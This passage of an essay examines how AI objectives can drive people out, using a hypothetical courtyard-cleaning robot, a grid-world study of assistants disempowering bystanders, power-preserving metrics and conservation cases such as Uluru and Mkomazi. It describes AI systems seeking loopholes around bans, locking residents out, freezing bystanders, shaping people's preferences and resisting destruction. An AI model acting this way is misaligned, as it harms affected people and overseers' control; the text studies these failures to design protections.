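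Sometimes no weight works. Their example is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit such as 0.5. The right answer is where sin x is 0.5. A program that minimises cos x + c × sin x never reaches it, whatever the weight c. If c is less than 1, the program goes to π/2, where sin x is 1, above the limit. If c is more than 1, it goes to 0, where sin x is 0, much lower than the limit requires.

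The courtyard case is similar. Suppose everyone agrees that the gate should be open for 12 hours a day, and the robot can lock and unlock it without penalty. The robot keeps the gate locked all day if the weight is below 0.25 and open all day if it is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, every schedule scores the same.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a fixed rule makes engineers more accountable than a weight does, which seems especially relevant to people's homes. Lowering a weight from 0.25 to 0.2 can pass for routine tuning, even though the engineer has decided that the robot may eventually lock the residents out. Residents can check a rule that the gate must be open for 12 hours a day, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly.

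They don't recommend constraints for every goal, because weighted terms in the objective suit real preferences, constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a system that obeys a constraint in training may break it in new conditions.

### Forbidding exclusion

Suppose the designers drop the weight and forbid the robot to lock the gate. The robot can still remove the benches. This loses it 8 points but drives away half the residents, which halves the litter and saves the robot half a point an hour. It comes out ahead after 16 hours, sooner than it would have by locking the gate. The robot will now remove the benches whenever it plans more than 16 hours ahead, even over periods longer than 24 hours, for which it would have locked the gate without the ban.

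*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that covers AI alignment, describes the general pattern. If designers forbid the highest-scoring plan, a system that searches for high scores will often pick a very similar one. In the entry's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers forbid heroin, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug not on their list, and later paying other people to administer the heroin.

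The entry predicts this only when the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal, in a setting too complicated for designers to describe every plan that resembles the forbidden one. Someone banning the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check all the ways to make a courtyard unwelcoming.

When a rule forbids something, people also look for the closest alternative it allows. The Indian Supreme Court's order on Megamalai left room for this because it limited forced removal but withheld services from the people who stayed.

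In the discussion below the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepts the argument but doubts that sensible developers would build such a system. He thinks a plan to maximise something and patch the bad solutions one at a time looks doomed from the start. He may well be right about advanced AI, but it is easy to imagine a company selling a household robot with a cleanliness score and a list of banned actions.

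To cover the benches, the rule has to refer to effects, for example by forbidding the robot to do anything it expects to reduce a resident's use of the courtyard. This would also cover the "Closed for cleaning" sign. The rule has to protect each resident separately, because a rule about the total number of residents would let the robot replace four messy people with four tidy ones. It also needs some tolerance, since even mopping keeps people off the paving for ten minutes, and a robot that gains when people are absent will probably use all the tolerance it is given.

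A rule about effects works only as well as the robot predicts those effects. If the robot doesn't expect anyone to mind losing the benches, it can remove them without breaking the rule. Designers would have to count the residents' visits and ask anyone who stops coming why.

Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. The courtyard robot might be allowed to pick up litter, sweep and empty bins. It then can't remove the benches, even if nobody thought to forbid it. It also can't put out extra bins unless someone adds that to the list. And it could still drive people away with permitted actions, for example by sweeping around their feet every lunchtime.

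### Protecting what people can do

Some researchers want to measure exclusion by how much people can still influence what happens next through their own actions, which is called empowerment. Researchers usually express it in bits, as the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state that follows.

Suppose a resident outside the gate is equally likely to push it or to stay where she is. If the gate always opens when pushed, her choice determines whether she ends up inside or outside, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the gate jams half the time, her empowerment is about 0.31 bits. If the robot has locked the gate, she ends up outside whatever she does, and her empowerment is 0. Locking the gate hardly changes relative reachability, the measure used in some side-effect penalties, because the robot can always unlock it, but it reduces the resident's empowerment because she can't.

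Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used empowerment to study bystanders, meaning people affected by an AI system that isn't working for them. In their setting, an assistant helps one user while a bystander goes about their own business in the same space. They add up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight. The assistant has disempowered the bystander if this total is lower than it would have been under a reference assistant.

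Their theorem is about actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's present and future empowerment by at least 0.3 bits. If everything else it does restores at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on how often an assistant chooses these actions, which may differ between two assistants in the same room.

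The researchers tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grid rooms with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

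| What the assistant can do | Objective: increase the user's empowerment | Objective: infer the user's goal and help reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that increases the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it estimates the future, so it gains less by stopping those movements. Neither objective mentions the bystander. As in the courtyard, greater ability sometimes made exclusion more common and sometimes less common.

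The researchers also watched some of the worst cases. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Freezing is exclusion by cause, because the bystander's movements interfere with what the assistant is trying to do.

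The range of 27% to 96% doesn't show how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The researchers' program built layouts in which boxes could trap the user at the start, so moving boxes mattered more than it would in most rooms. The simulated people followed fixed plans regardless of what the assistant did, and the measure covered only the next three steps. The reference assistant itself moved boxes at random, so the comparison doesn't show how the bystander would have fared with no assistant.

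Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that who should take priority is an open question. Using a sum also brings back the problem that a large enough gain for the user can outweigh the bystander's loss.

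### People who are already gone

In one sampled layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left it there. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. Their measure detects it because it compares the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. A comparison with doing nothing, as in the vat experiment, would have missed it.

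This is encouraging for people who are already shut out when an AI system encounters them, but only if the reference assistant can let them back in and the measure includes them. If the key to the courtyard is lost, the residents have no empowerment under either assistant, so the difference is zero. The paper's method calculates empowerment for the user and the bystander on the grid, so a villager whom officials moved away last year wouldn't be counted.

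Even for someone on the list, empowerment isn't tied to a particular place. If officials move a family to a larger plot 600 kilometres away, the family may have as many options as before, or more. The measure could then show no loss, even though the family has lost its home.

Tong and colleagues trained an agent to rescue the person in the vat. The agent could imagine being trapped because it could fall into a vat itself and learn how that affected its own prospects. A land-management system can't lose a home or a grazing right, so it would have to learn what those losses mean in some other way.

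Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure for whole populations. They define a person's power I as, roughly, the number of different goals the person could achieve, expressed in bits. Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can be sure of any of four has 2. They then combine everyone's power into a single score,

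P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where the sum runs over all the people on a given list, and ξ sets how strongly the score protects those with the least power.

Suppose each of the four residents can choose to be inside or outside the courtyard, so each has 1 bit of power, and let ξ be 2. Each contributes a quarter to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If the robot locks one resident out, her power falls to 0 bits and her contribution rises to 1. The other three still add something to the sum however much power they gain, so it stays above 1 and P is negative.

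Large enough gains to other people can override this protection. With five residents, the robot could lock one out and still raise P by giving each of the other four more than 2 bits. ξ would have to be about 10 to protect one person against gains to everyone else in a village of 1,000. The formula also protects only a person's overall power, so, like empowerment, it allows new options elsewhere to make up for the loss of a home.

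The list matters even more here. If a resident is already locked out when the robot starts but her name is on the list, she accounts for more than half of the sum, and letting her back in raises P from about −0.81 to 0. Of the designs here, this one gives a system the clearest reason to undo an earlier exclusion. But if the list includes only the people currently in the courtyard, her departure removes her term from the sum and raises P from 0 to about 0.42, so the robot would gain by getting rid of people. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by treating the list as fixed, and acknowledge that who counts is still an open question in large settings.

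They have worked out what the score implies only in small theoretical models, and some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. For example, the robot would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because people have more power with a working robot. They also suggest using such a score as a constraint, so that human power never falls below its starting level, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy.

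### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell proposes building machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do and say. *If We Succeed* describes the mathematical version, called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches and listens to the person.

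Suppose the courtyard robot assigns a 10% chance that the residents' use of the courtyard is worth 1 point per resident-hour and a 90% chance that it's worth nothing. The average is 0.1 points per resident-hour, which is too low to protect them. Over 100 hours, the robot's expected loss is 60 points with the gate open and 20 with it locked. If it has to act on its current information, it locks the gate.

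Now suppose it can ask and get a truthful answer, but loses 1 point for asking. It has a 10% chance of learning that the courtyard matters, in which case it leaves the gate open and gains 300 points (400 for the residents' use minus 100 for litter). Otherwise it locks the gate and loses 20. Including the point lost for asking, it gains 11 points on average, 31 more than if it locked the gate straight away.

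Russell makes the same distinction in general terms. If a machine can never learn more about what people want, its uncertainty amounts to a fixed objective that averages the possibilities. Uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only when it can get more evidence, and a robot that is certain the residents don't matter has no reason to ask anyone whether they do.

Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, these machines have no incentive to stop a person from switching them off (since the person may know something they don't), tend to avoid changing things whose value they don't know, and tend to give people more options even when they know nothing about what people want. Heitzig and Potham get similar behaviour from a robot that only tries to increase human power. In a simplified model where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, their robot asks for one confirmation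 before it obeys.

A promising answer to the bench problem is to have the robot ask before it removes the benches, because somebody would say no. But it has to ask the right people. If a landlord owns the robot and finds the residents a nuisance, asking the landlord won't protect them. Russell lists decisions that affect several people as an open problem, including what to do about "the preferences of evil individuals".

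The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the dilemma from Russell's book *Human Compatible* in its introduction to a 2020 podcast interview with him. If everyone has a machine that serves only its owner, the people who care least about others benefit. Laws against antisocial behaviour might not help, because a very intelligent machine could find the loopholes. A machine that serves everybody equally might leave its owner to help people who are worse off, and then few customers would buy it.

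People's preferences also change, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually shape them to make them easier to satisfy. If the courtyard is unpleasant for long enough, the residents may stop wanting to sit there, and when the robot finally asks about the benches, they may truthfully say they don't mind.

### What a hired cleaner would understand

A human cleaner with the same instructions wouldn't lock the gate, even though nobody had told her not to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing an AI's reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that no contract covers everything. Its writers can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers should expect reward functions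 to be incomplete for similar reasons.

Their example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room, who one day finds a vase in her way. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around it because she knows that her employer, a court or her neighbours would treat breaking it as wrong. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term.

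Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to predict which actions a community would condemn, and should count predicted condemnation against an action. They argue against building in a fixed set of values because the right answer changes with the setting. People might not mind a robot breaking a vase while moving boxes of urgently needed medical equipment, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

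Economics also offers a more immediate lesson. When an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, strong rewards for the measurable part can damage the rest. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, if designers cut the penalty for litter from 1 point to 0.1 and leave the penalty for locking the gate at 20, the robot locks it only if it plans more than 200 hours ahead. The robot also has less incentive to clean well, but that may be acceptable.

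Implied terms protect people only if the community would object to excluding them. The Yosemite officials who found the Native village unsightly wouldn't have objected to clearing it. In a city, a system that learns from complaints may learn to treat people who live in vehicles as the problem. A robot may therefore read the local norms correctly and find that they support removing people.

### Won't a capable AI simply know that people belong?

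Some readers will think all these designs are unnecessary for a modern AI system, and the example of a robot that takes its litter score literally may be out of date. A language model told to keep a courtyard clean has already learned what courtyards are for. Heitzig and Potham (2025) say in passing in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their paper, that systems based on language models already understand social norms.

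People rarely mean a request literally. In an example from the podcast's introduction, someone who asks for a cup of coffee probably assumes there is somewhere nearby to buy one at a reasonable price. If there isn't, the machine should come back and check instead of walking hundreds of miles. Someone who asks for a clean courtyard likewise assumes that the neighbours can go on using it. A system that understands this won't treat the estate agent's photograph as a request to remove the grandmother, and it will consider the baby before it opens the window.

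Understanding helps only if the system acts on it, though. OpenAI's coding models could presumably tell that a user had made edits on purpose, but the company still had to train them to leave those edits alone. Developers can do this for the cases they notice, but it is harder to be sure how a system will behave in the others, particularly if it also has a numerical score that improves when people leave.

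The objection also fails when the person giving the instruction wants people excluded, because exclusion isn't a misreading in that case. An AI system that managed an Indian national park and understood the 1972 wildlife law perfectly would know that herders weren't supposed to be there. It would probably also be better than a system that took instructions literally at finding out who was still grazing animals and which services they depended on.

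A landlord might tell a robot to keep the courtyard "nice" in the hope that the tenants will leave. A perceptive robot would recognize this, but whether it should help is a moral and legal question that a better understanding of the landlord's wishes can't answer.

In these cases, people need a protection that the person giving the instruction can't switch off. That could be a constraint set by law or by the developer, a list of protected people that somebody else keeps, or a rule that the system needs the residents' consent. A capable AI could make such a rule work much better, because it could recognise that removing the benches or stopping the bus amounts to eviction. But somebody first has to decide that the residents have a right to stay, and in the courtyard the landlord may not want to.

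## What does conservation practice show about goals that include residents?

Governments have had to decide in thousands of places whether residents have a right to stay, and since the early 1990s they have rewritten some of their conservation goals to let people stay. These goals may treat residents as part of the condition that managers want to keep, as a limit on what managers may do to reach it, or as participants in deciding what it should be. These roles protect residents to very different degrees.

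### Cultural landscapes, categories and Target 3

In 1992, the committee in charge of UNESCO's World Heritage List created a category for cultural landscapes. ICOMOS, the international council that advises the committee on cultural sites, defines them as combined works of nature and humankind. In one type, the "continuing landscape", people are still shaping the place, so the desired state includes them. The committee listed the rice terraces of the Philippine Cordilleras in 1995 and declared them in danger in 2001, partly because they were deteriorating as farmers abandoned them.

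A goal like that can pressure people to stay. Managers who need farmers to keep the terraces as they were have a reason to discourage them from moving to the city or building concrete houses. The category also didn't give residents a say in the decision. Brumann and Gfeller (2021), in *Cultural landscapes and the UNESCO World Heritage List*, call the category's benefit to non-European heritage largely a myth. They found that European countries' ambitions to list their own sites were crucial in shaping the category, and that representatives from the Global South were largely absent from that process.

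IUCN sorts protected areas into six categories by what managers are trying to achieve. *Guidelines for Applying Protected Area Management Categories* (Dudley 2008) presents the version managers use today. The strictest reserves admit few people except scientists, and Category II, national parks, is for large natural areas that people visit. Category V covers landscapes that long-established communities helped to create, so the residents are part of the desired state. Category VI allows people to use natural resources sustainably, which limits what managers can forbid, but managers could meet that goal just as well if nobody lived there.

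The categories don't specify who governs a protected area, which IUCN (2019) treats as a separate question. A government, a private owner, an Indigenous people or local community, or several of these together may govern it. An Indigenous community can therefore run a strict reserve, and a ministry can run a farmed valley without consulting the farmers. States still own and manage most protected areas, according to *Cornered by PAs* (Tauli-Corpuz, Alcorn and colleagues, 2020).

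The most ambitious current goal is Target 3 of the Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments agreed in Montreal in December 2022. Governments aim to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and inland waters, and of its seas, by 2030. The target calls for "equitably governed" areas and for "recognizing indigenous and traditional territories, where applicable" (International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, 2025). The Forest Peoples Programme's *Target 3 of the Global Biodiversity Framework* emphasises that the target ends with a duty to respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities, "including over their traditional territories".

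That duty limits how the goal may be pursued. "Equitably governed" suggests that residents should take part in decisions too, but doesn't specify how. The desired state is a percentage of the Earth's surface, and residents aren't part of it. A government behind schedule could raise its percentage by declaring a park around a village, and the Forest Peoples Programme warns that rushing to create protected areas on the old models could increase harm to Indigenous peoples.

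The phrase about territories might reverse this incentive. Corson, Hodson and Gray, in *Indigenous territorial rights in the Global Biodiversity Framework*, describe it as a "third pathway" to 30%, alongside protected areas and other conserved areas. If Indigenous land counts without becoming a park, a government can make as much progress by recognising the land's owners as by creating a park there, although the words "where applicable" give governments a lot of room to recognise very few owners.

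### Uluru

Uluru, a sandstone rock in central Australia, is sacred to the Anangu people. In 1958 the government took the area out of an Aboriginal reserve to make a park for tourists. According to the Australian Government's *Uluru-Kata Tjuta National Park Management Plan 2010-2020* (2010), Anangu were then discouraged from visiting while motels went up at the foot of the rock. In 1979 they claimed the land. A commissioner found that the land had traditional owners, but that nobody could claim it because the government had declared it a national park two years earlier.

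The government gave the Anangu the title in 1985 anyway. A land trust now holds the whole park for its traditional owners and leases it until 2084 to the Director of National Parks, a federal official. The Anangu couldn't have taken the land without the park. The Senior Advisory Group's *Advice to the Minister for the Environment* (2021) explains, in its review of Uluru and two other jointly managed parks, that land rights law requires the owners of such land to lease it back.

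The park's board has twelve members. The traditional owners nominate eight. Two federal ministers and the Northern Territory government nominate one each, subject to Anangu approval, according to Parks Australia's *Uluru-Kata Tjuta National Park*. The Director is the twelfth member.

The current management plan (Australian Government, 2021) sorts decisions by their likely effects. After consulting the owners, the Director can approve routine actions, such as repairs, that have at most a negligible effect on the park or on people's interests. Anything with a larger effect, such as a new road or a new type of business, needs the board's approval. The Director can't grant a sublease without the consent of the land trust and the Central Land Council, which represents the owners. If Parliament changes the law in a way that breaks the lease and seriously harms the owners, the trust can end the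 lease on 18 months' notice, but it must negotiate in good faith for a new one.

The park's official purpose has hardly changed. It is still "the preservation of the area in its natural condition", together with public enjoyment. Most of the park is in Category II, where managers must consider Indigenous people's needs only "to the extent that they do not conflict" with principles such as keeping the place natural. The plan puts Mutitjulu, the Anangu community inside the park, in its own zone under Category VI. An agent that optimised the official purpose alone might count the township as damage. The township's main protection is that the Anangu own the land and hold most of the seats on the board.

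Motels were damaging the area around Uluru, so the government moved tourist lodging outside the park, and the last motels closed in 1984. Meanwhile, a permanent Anangu community grew up around a store that opened in 1972. Officials at Yosemite, by contrast, had torn down residents' cabins and kept the hotels. Rangers at Uluru now combine Anangu land management, including traditional burning, with Western science.

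It took much longer to stop tourists from climbing Uluṟu, which Anangu law generally forbids. In 1985 an Anangu spokesman said his people didn't like the climbing but would allow it for now, according to Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park's *Uluṟu climb closure*. In the 1990s, visitors were asked on signs not to climb. In 2010 the board set conditions for a ban, including that fewer than 20% of visitors were climbing, according to Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park (2017). The board voted unanimously in 2017 to close the climb, and the ban began in October 2019, 34 years after the Anangu got their land back.

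IUCN's *Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park* (2025) rates the park's conservation outlook as "Good". The rating is evidence that a park can be in good condition with a community living in it. It can't show that joint management is the reason, because there is no matching park without residents to compare it with.

### When the board is only a formality

The owners held a majority on the board but had less control than one might expect. The Senior Advisory Group, which the environment minister had appointed, found an almost complete lack of trust at Uluru, Kakadu and Booderee, the three parks it reviewed. Parks Australia, the agency that runs the parks, had behaved "not as a lessee but as the de facto titleholder". The Director had often made decisions alone and told the boards afterwards.

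The law allowed much of this. It makes the Director responsible for decisions about the parks, and past Directors could overrule the boards. If a board and the Director disagree about a management plan, the environment minister decides, and the minister is part of the government that leases the land. In July 2020, Kakadu's board passed a vote of no confidence in the Director and senior staff.

Some of the failures were more mundane. At Booderee, the Director promised in a 2003 lease to help plan and seek funding for a cultural centre. Nearly twenty years later nobody had built it, and some of the elders who fought for it had died. The boards also received reports that made it hard to tell whether managers were carrying out their plans, which made it harder for members to object when promises were broken.

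The owners had one power that didn't depend on meetings, which was to close parts of the parks to visitors. They used it when they believed officials had disregarded their rights.

In April 2026 the Anangu owners of Uluru and the government agreed to change the lease. Negotiations had begun in 2013, according to the Central Land Council's *Anangu traditional owners sign updated Uluru lease*. The Australian Government's *Uluru-Kata Tjuta lease update strengthens joint management and doubles revenue for Anangu* reports that the owners' share of park revenue rose from 25% to 50%. The park also has to fill half its full-time-equivalent jobs with Anangu by 2030. These are real gains, but it will take a few years to see whether officials keep the new promises better than they kept the old ones.

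### Do forests do better without residents?

Uluru is one desert park. Researchers have compared far more places in tropical forests, where they can use satellites to count fires and clearings.

The main difficulty in comparing strict reserves with inhabited territories is that some are more remote than others. Suppose a strict reserve in mountains far from any road lost 2% of its forest in a decade. Unprotected forest across the country lost 10%, but unprotected forest in similar mountains lost only 3%, so the reserve prevented a loss of about 1 percentage point, not 8. Suppose also that an Indigenous territory beside a highway lost 5%, while unprotected forest along the same highway lost 20%. The territory lost a larger share of its forest than the reserve did, but it prevented a loss of 15 points.

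To correct for this, researchers match each protected spot with an unprotected one that faced similar pressure, then compare the two. Andrew Nelson and Kenneth Chomitz did this across the tropics in 2011, using fires as a sign of clearing. They matched points within the same country by rainfall, slope, elevation, and distance to roads and cities. In Latin America, strict protection reduced the share of points that burned by about 3 to 4 percentage points, and mixed-use protection by about 5 to 6. Indigenous areas reduced it by about 16 points, more than two and a half times what the uncorrected comparison suggested. Mixed-use areas also reduced fires more than strict ones in Asia, but the African sample was too small to draw a conclusion.

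Other results favour strict protection. Christoph Nolte and colleagues (2013) studied 292 protected areas in the Brazilian Amazon. At any given level of pressure, strict reserves prevented more deforestation than areas where people could use the forest sustainably. Indigenous lands did particularly well where pressure was high. Tauli-Corpuz and colleagues fairly cite this study as evidence that Indigenous lands are as effective as parks, but they don't mention the result about sustainable-use areas. Tauli-Corpuz was the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples at the time, and her paper argues for a change in policy.

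They also report that Indigenous territories in Panama lost 1.38% of their forest a year, practically the same as the 1.42% lost in public protected areas. Forest loss was 6.6% outside the territories and 4.2% outside the protected areas, so the territories may have been under more pressure. These are simple comparisons, though, and matching might change them in either direction.

Matching can only correct for what researchers have measured. An Indigenous territory may be more sparsely populated than the land around it, or have owners who are better at keeping loggers out. Legal title may also matter. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) found that deforestation fell inside Brazilian Indigenous territories with full property rights, but not in those still waiting for them. An earlier study by Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found no effect from formal recognition.

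Satellites also miss a lot, including the effects of hunting. Hunters can empty a forest of large mammals without felling a tree, so a territory with excellent forest cover may still have few tapirs. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a forest with residents will do worse than one without them. How the forest does depends on who the residents are, what they do and what would happen to the land without them. I expect their presence alone to be a poor predictor of the forest's future.

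### Who belongs at Mkomazi?

A goal that includes residents requires some way to decide who counts as a resident. At Mkomazi, in northern Tanzania, people have decided this in several ways, and each one left somebody out.

When the colonial government made Mkomazi a game reserve in 1951, it allowed some Parakuyo herding families to stay with a few thousand animals but evicted Maasai herders and families from other groups. More herders arrived over the following decades, some with help from the Parakuyo residents and others against their wishes. By the mid-1980s there were about 80,000 cattle in the reserve. The government then ended all grazing permission, and by July 1988 it had evicted every herder.

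Maasai and Parakuyo herders went to court to claim customary rights and lost, though their case attracted international sympathy. Sambaa and Pare herders had also grazed thousands of cattle there, and Brockington and his co-authors point out that this sympathy did not extend to non-Indigenous groups who had lived in the area longer. In this context, being "Indigenous" is a political status as much as a question of who came first. Groups need contacts, passports and patrons to gain recognition, and many poor people have none of these.

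The same authors strongly support Indigenous rights, and so do I, but a family's need for pasture doesn't depend on whether an international organisation recognises its people as Indigenous. If only Indigenous people are listed as residents, a government can respect the rights of everyone on the list and still ruin their neighbours' livelihoods.

Length of residence doesn't solve the problem either. India's Forest Rights Act requires non-tribal families to prove three generations of residence, which favours people with documents. A recent settler can also lose her only home. But if everyone who arrives gains a permanent right to bring in cattle, earlier residents may lose their grazing along with the wildlife. A fair rule could let existing households stay while limiting new arrivals and herd sizes. At Mkomazi, this would have meant restricting the 80,000 cattle without treating every herder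 as a trespasser.

Visitors have a weaker claim than residents because they can go home. They can reasonably expect some access, but the climbers at Uluru lost a day out, while people evicted from a reserve may lose their living. Commercial hunters may also have a living at stake, but the damage they do can justify stopping them whether or not they live there. Australia lets Aboriginal people hunt and gather in the park at Uluru, but not for sale. This rule restricts commercial hunting and gathering without requiring anyone to leave.

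It seems best to ask separately what a person would lose by leaving and what harm their activity does. For example, a herder might have a strong right to stay in her house but a weak right to keep 500 cows.

### What a task specification could borrow

Nobody wrote these conservation rules for software, so applying them to an AI system is an inference from the cases above, and nobody has tested it. For the courtyard robot, a specification that borrowed from them might read:

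- The residents are all the people who live around the courtyard, including anyone who is currently locked out. The tenants' association keeps the list, and people who think they belong on it can apply.
- The robot may close part of the courtyard for up to 15 minutes to clean. It must get a resident's own consent before doing anything that would keep her out for longer or make her come less often.
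- Residents may eat, play and sit in the courtyard. Litter from these activities doesn't lower the robot's score if the robot clears it within ten minutes.
- Any resident can object to what the robot is doing or to the goal itself. The robot then stops the disputed action until somebody other than the landlord has decided.
- The instructions expire after a year. Until the residents renew them, the robot may sweep, but it may not close anything.

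The list works much like the lease at Uluru, which protects "relevant Aboriginals". The 2010 plan defines these as the traditional owners, other Aboriginal people entitled to use or occupy the park, and people the owners allow to live there. People stay on such a list even if they are absent. People can also apply to join the list because of what happened at Mkomazi.

The 15-minute limit copies the distinction between routine and other decisions, so the robot can mop without asking for consent each time. Each resident has to consent individually because a vote would let three tidy neighbours exclude the messy one. Similarly, the board at Uluru protects the Anangu as a group but not necessarily each of them.

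The rule about permitted uses changes the robot's incentives as well as its options. A robot that always clears litter within ten minutes loses no points by leaving the gate open, but would still lose 20 by locking it. If the robot falls behind, it would start losing points again, so the designers shouldn't rely on this rule alone.

Residents need a way to contest the goal because following it faithfully may harm them. Tauli-Corpuz and colleagues note that conservation already has globally endorsed principles for handling grievances, but nobody has applied them. An objection should therefore automatically stop the action being challenged. Whoever decides the dispute should also be more independent than the Australian minister.

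A goal with an expiry date needs a safe default in case it runs out before a new one is ready. The management plan for Uluru lasts ten years, with an audit in the fifth. The previous plan expired in January 2020 and the government didn't register its successor until September 2021, so managers worked under the general provisions of the law for over a year and a half. A robot whose goal has expired should fall back on the version of its task that excludes nobody.

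### What doesn't carry over to software

The Anangu have a legal title, and the owners of all three parks have shown that they can close a road. Being named in a robot's configuration file doesn't give residents that kind of power. If the robot holds the only key to the gate, the residents' right to object depends on the robot or its operator respecting it. Giving every resident a key that the robot can't disable might protect them better than anything in the specification.

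Institutions also act slowly, which gives people time to organise. Auditing a park every five years may be tolerable when a new road takes years to approve. But the robot can lock the gate in a minute, so residents have to consent before it acts.

Park staff often know the people a decision affects, but software has to identify residents. A robot that identifies everyone in the courtyard needs cameras and records, which a hostile landlord could use to find out who has been sleeping on a friend's sofa.

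Software might protect residents better in one respect. The law allowed the Director to overrule the boards, whereas a developer could build a system that can't remove residents without their recorded consent. But the record wouldn't show whether somebody had pressured them into agreeing.
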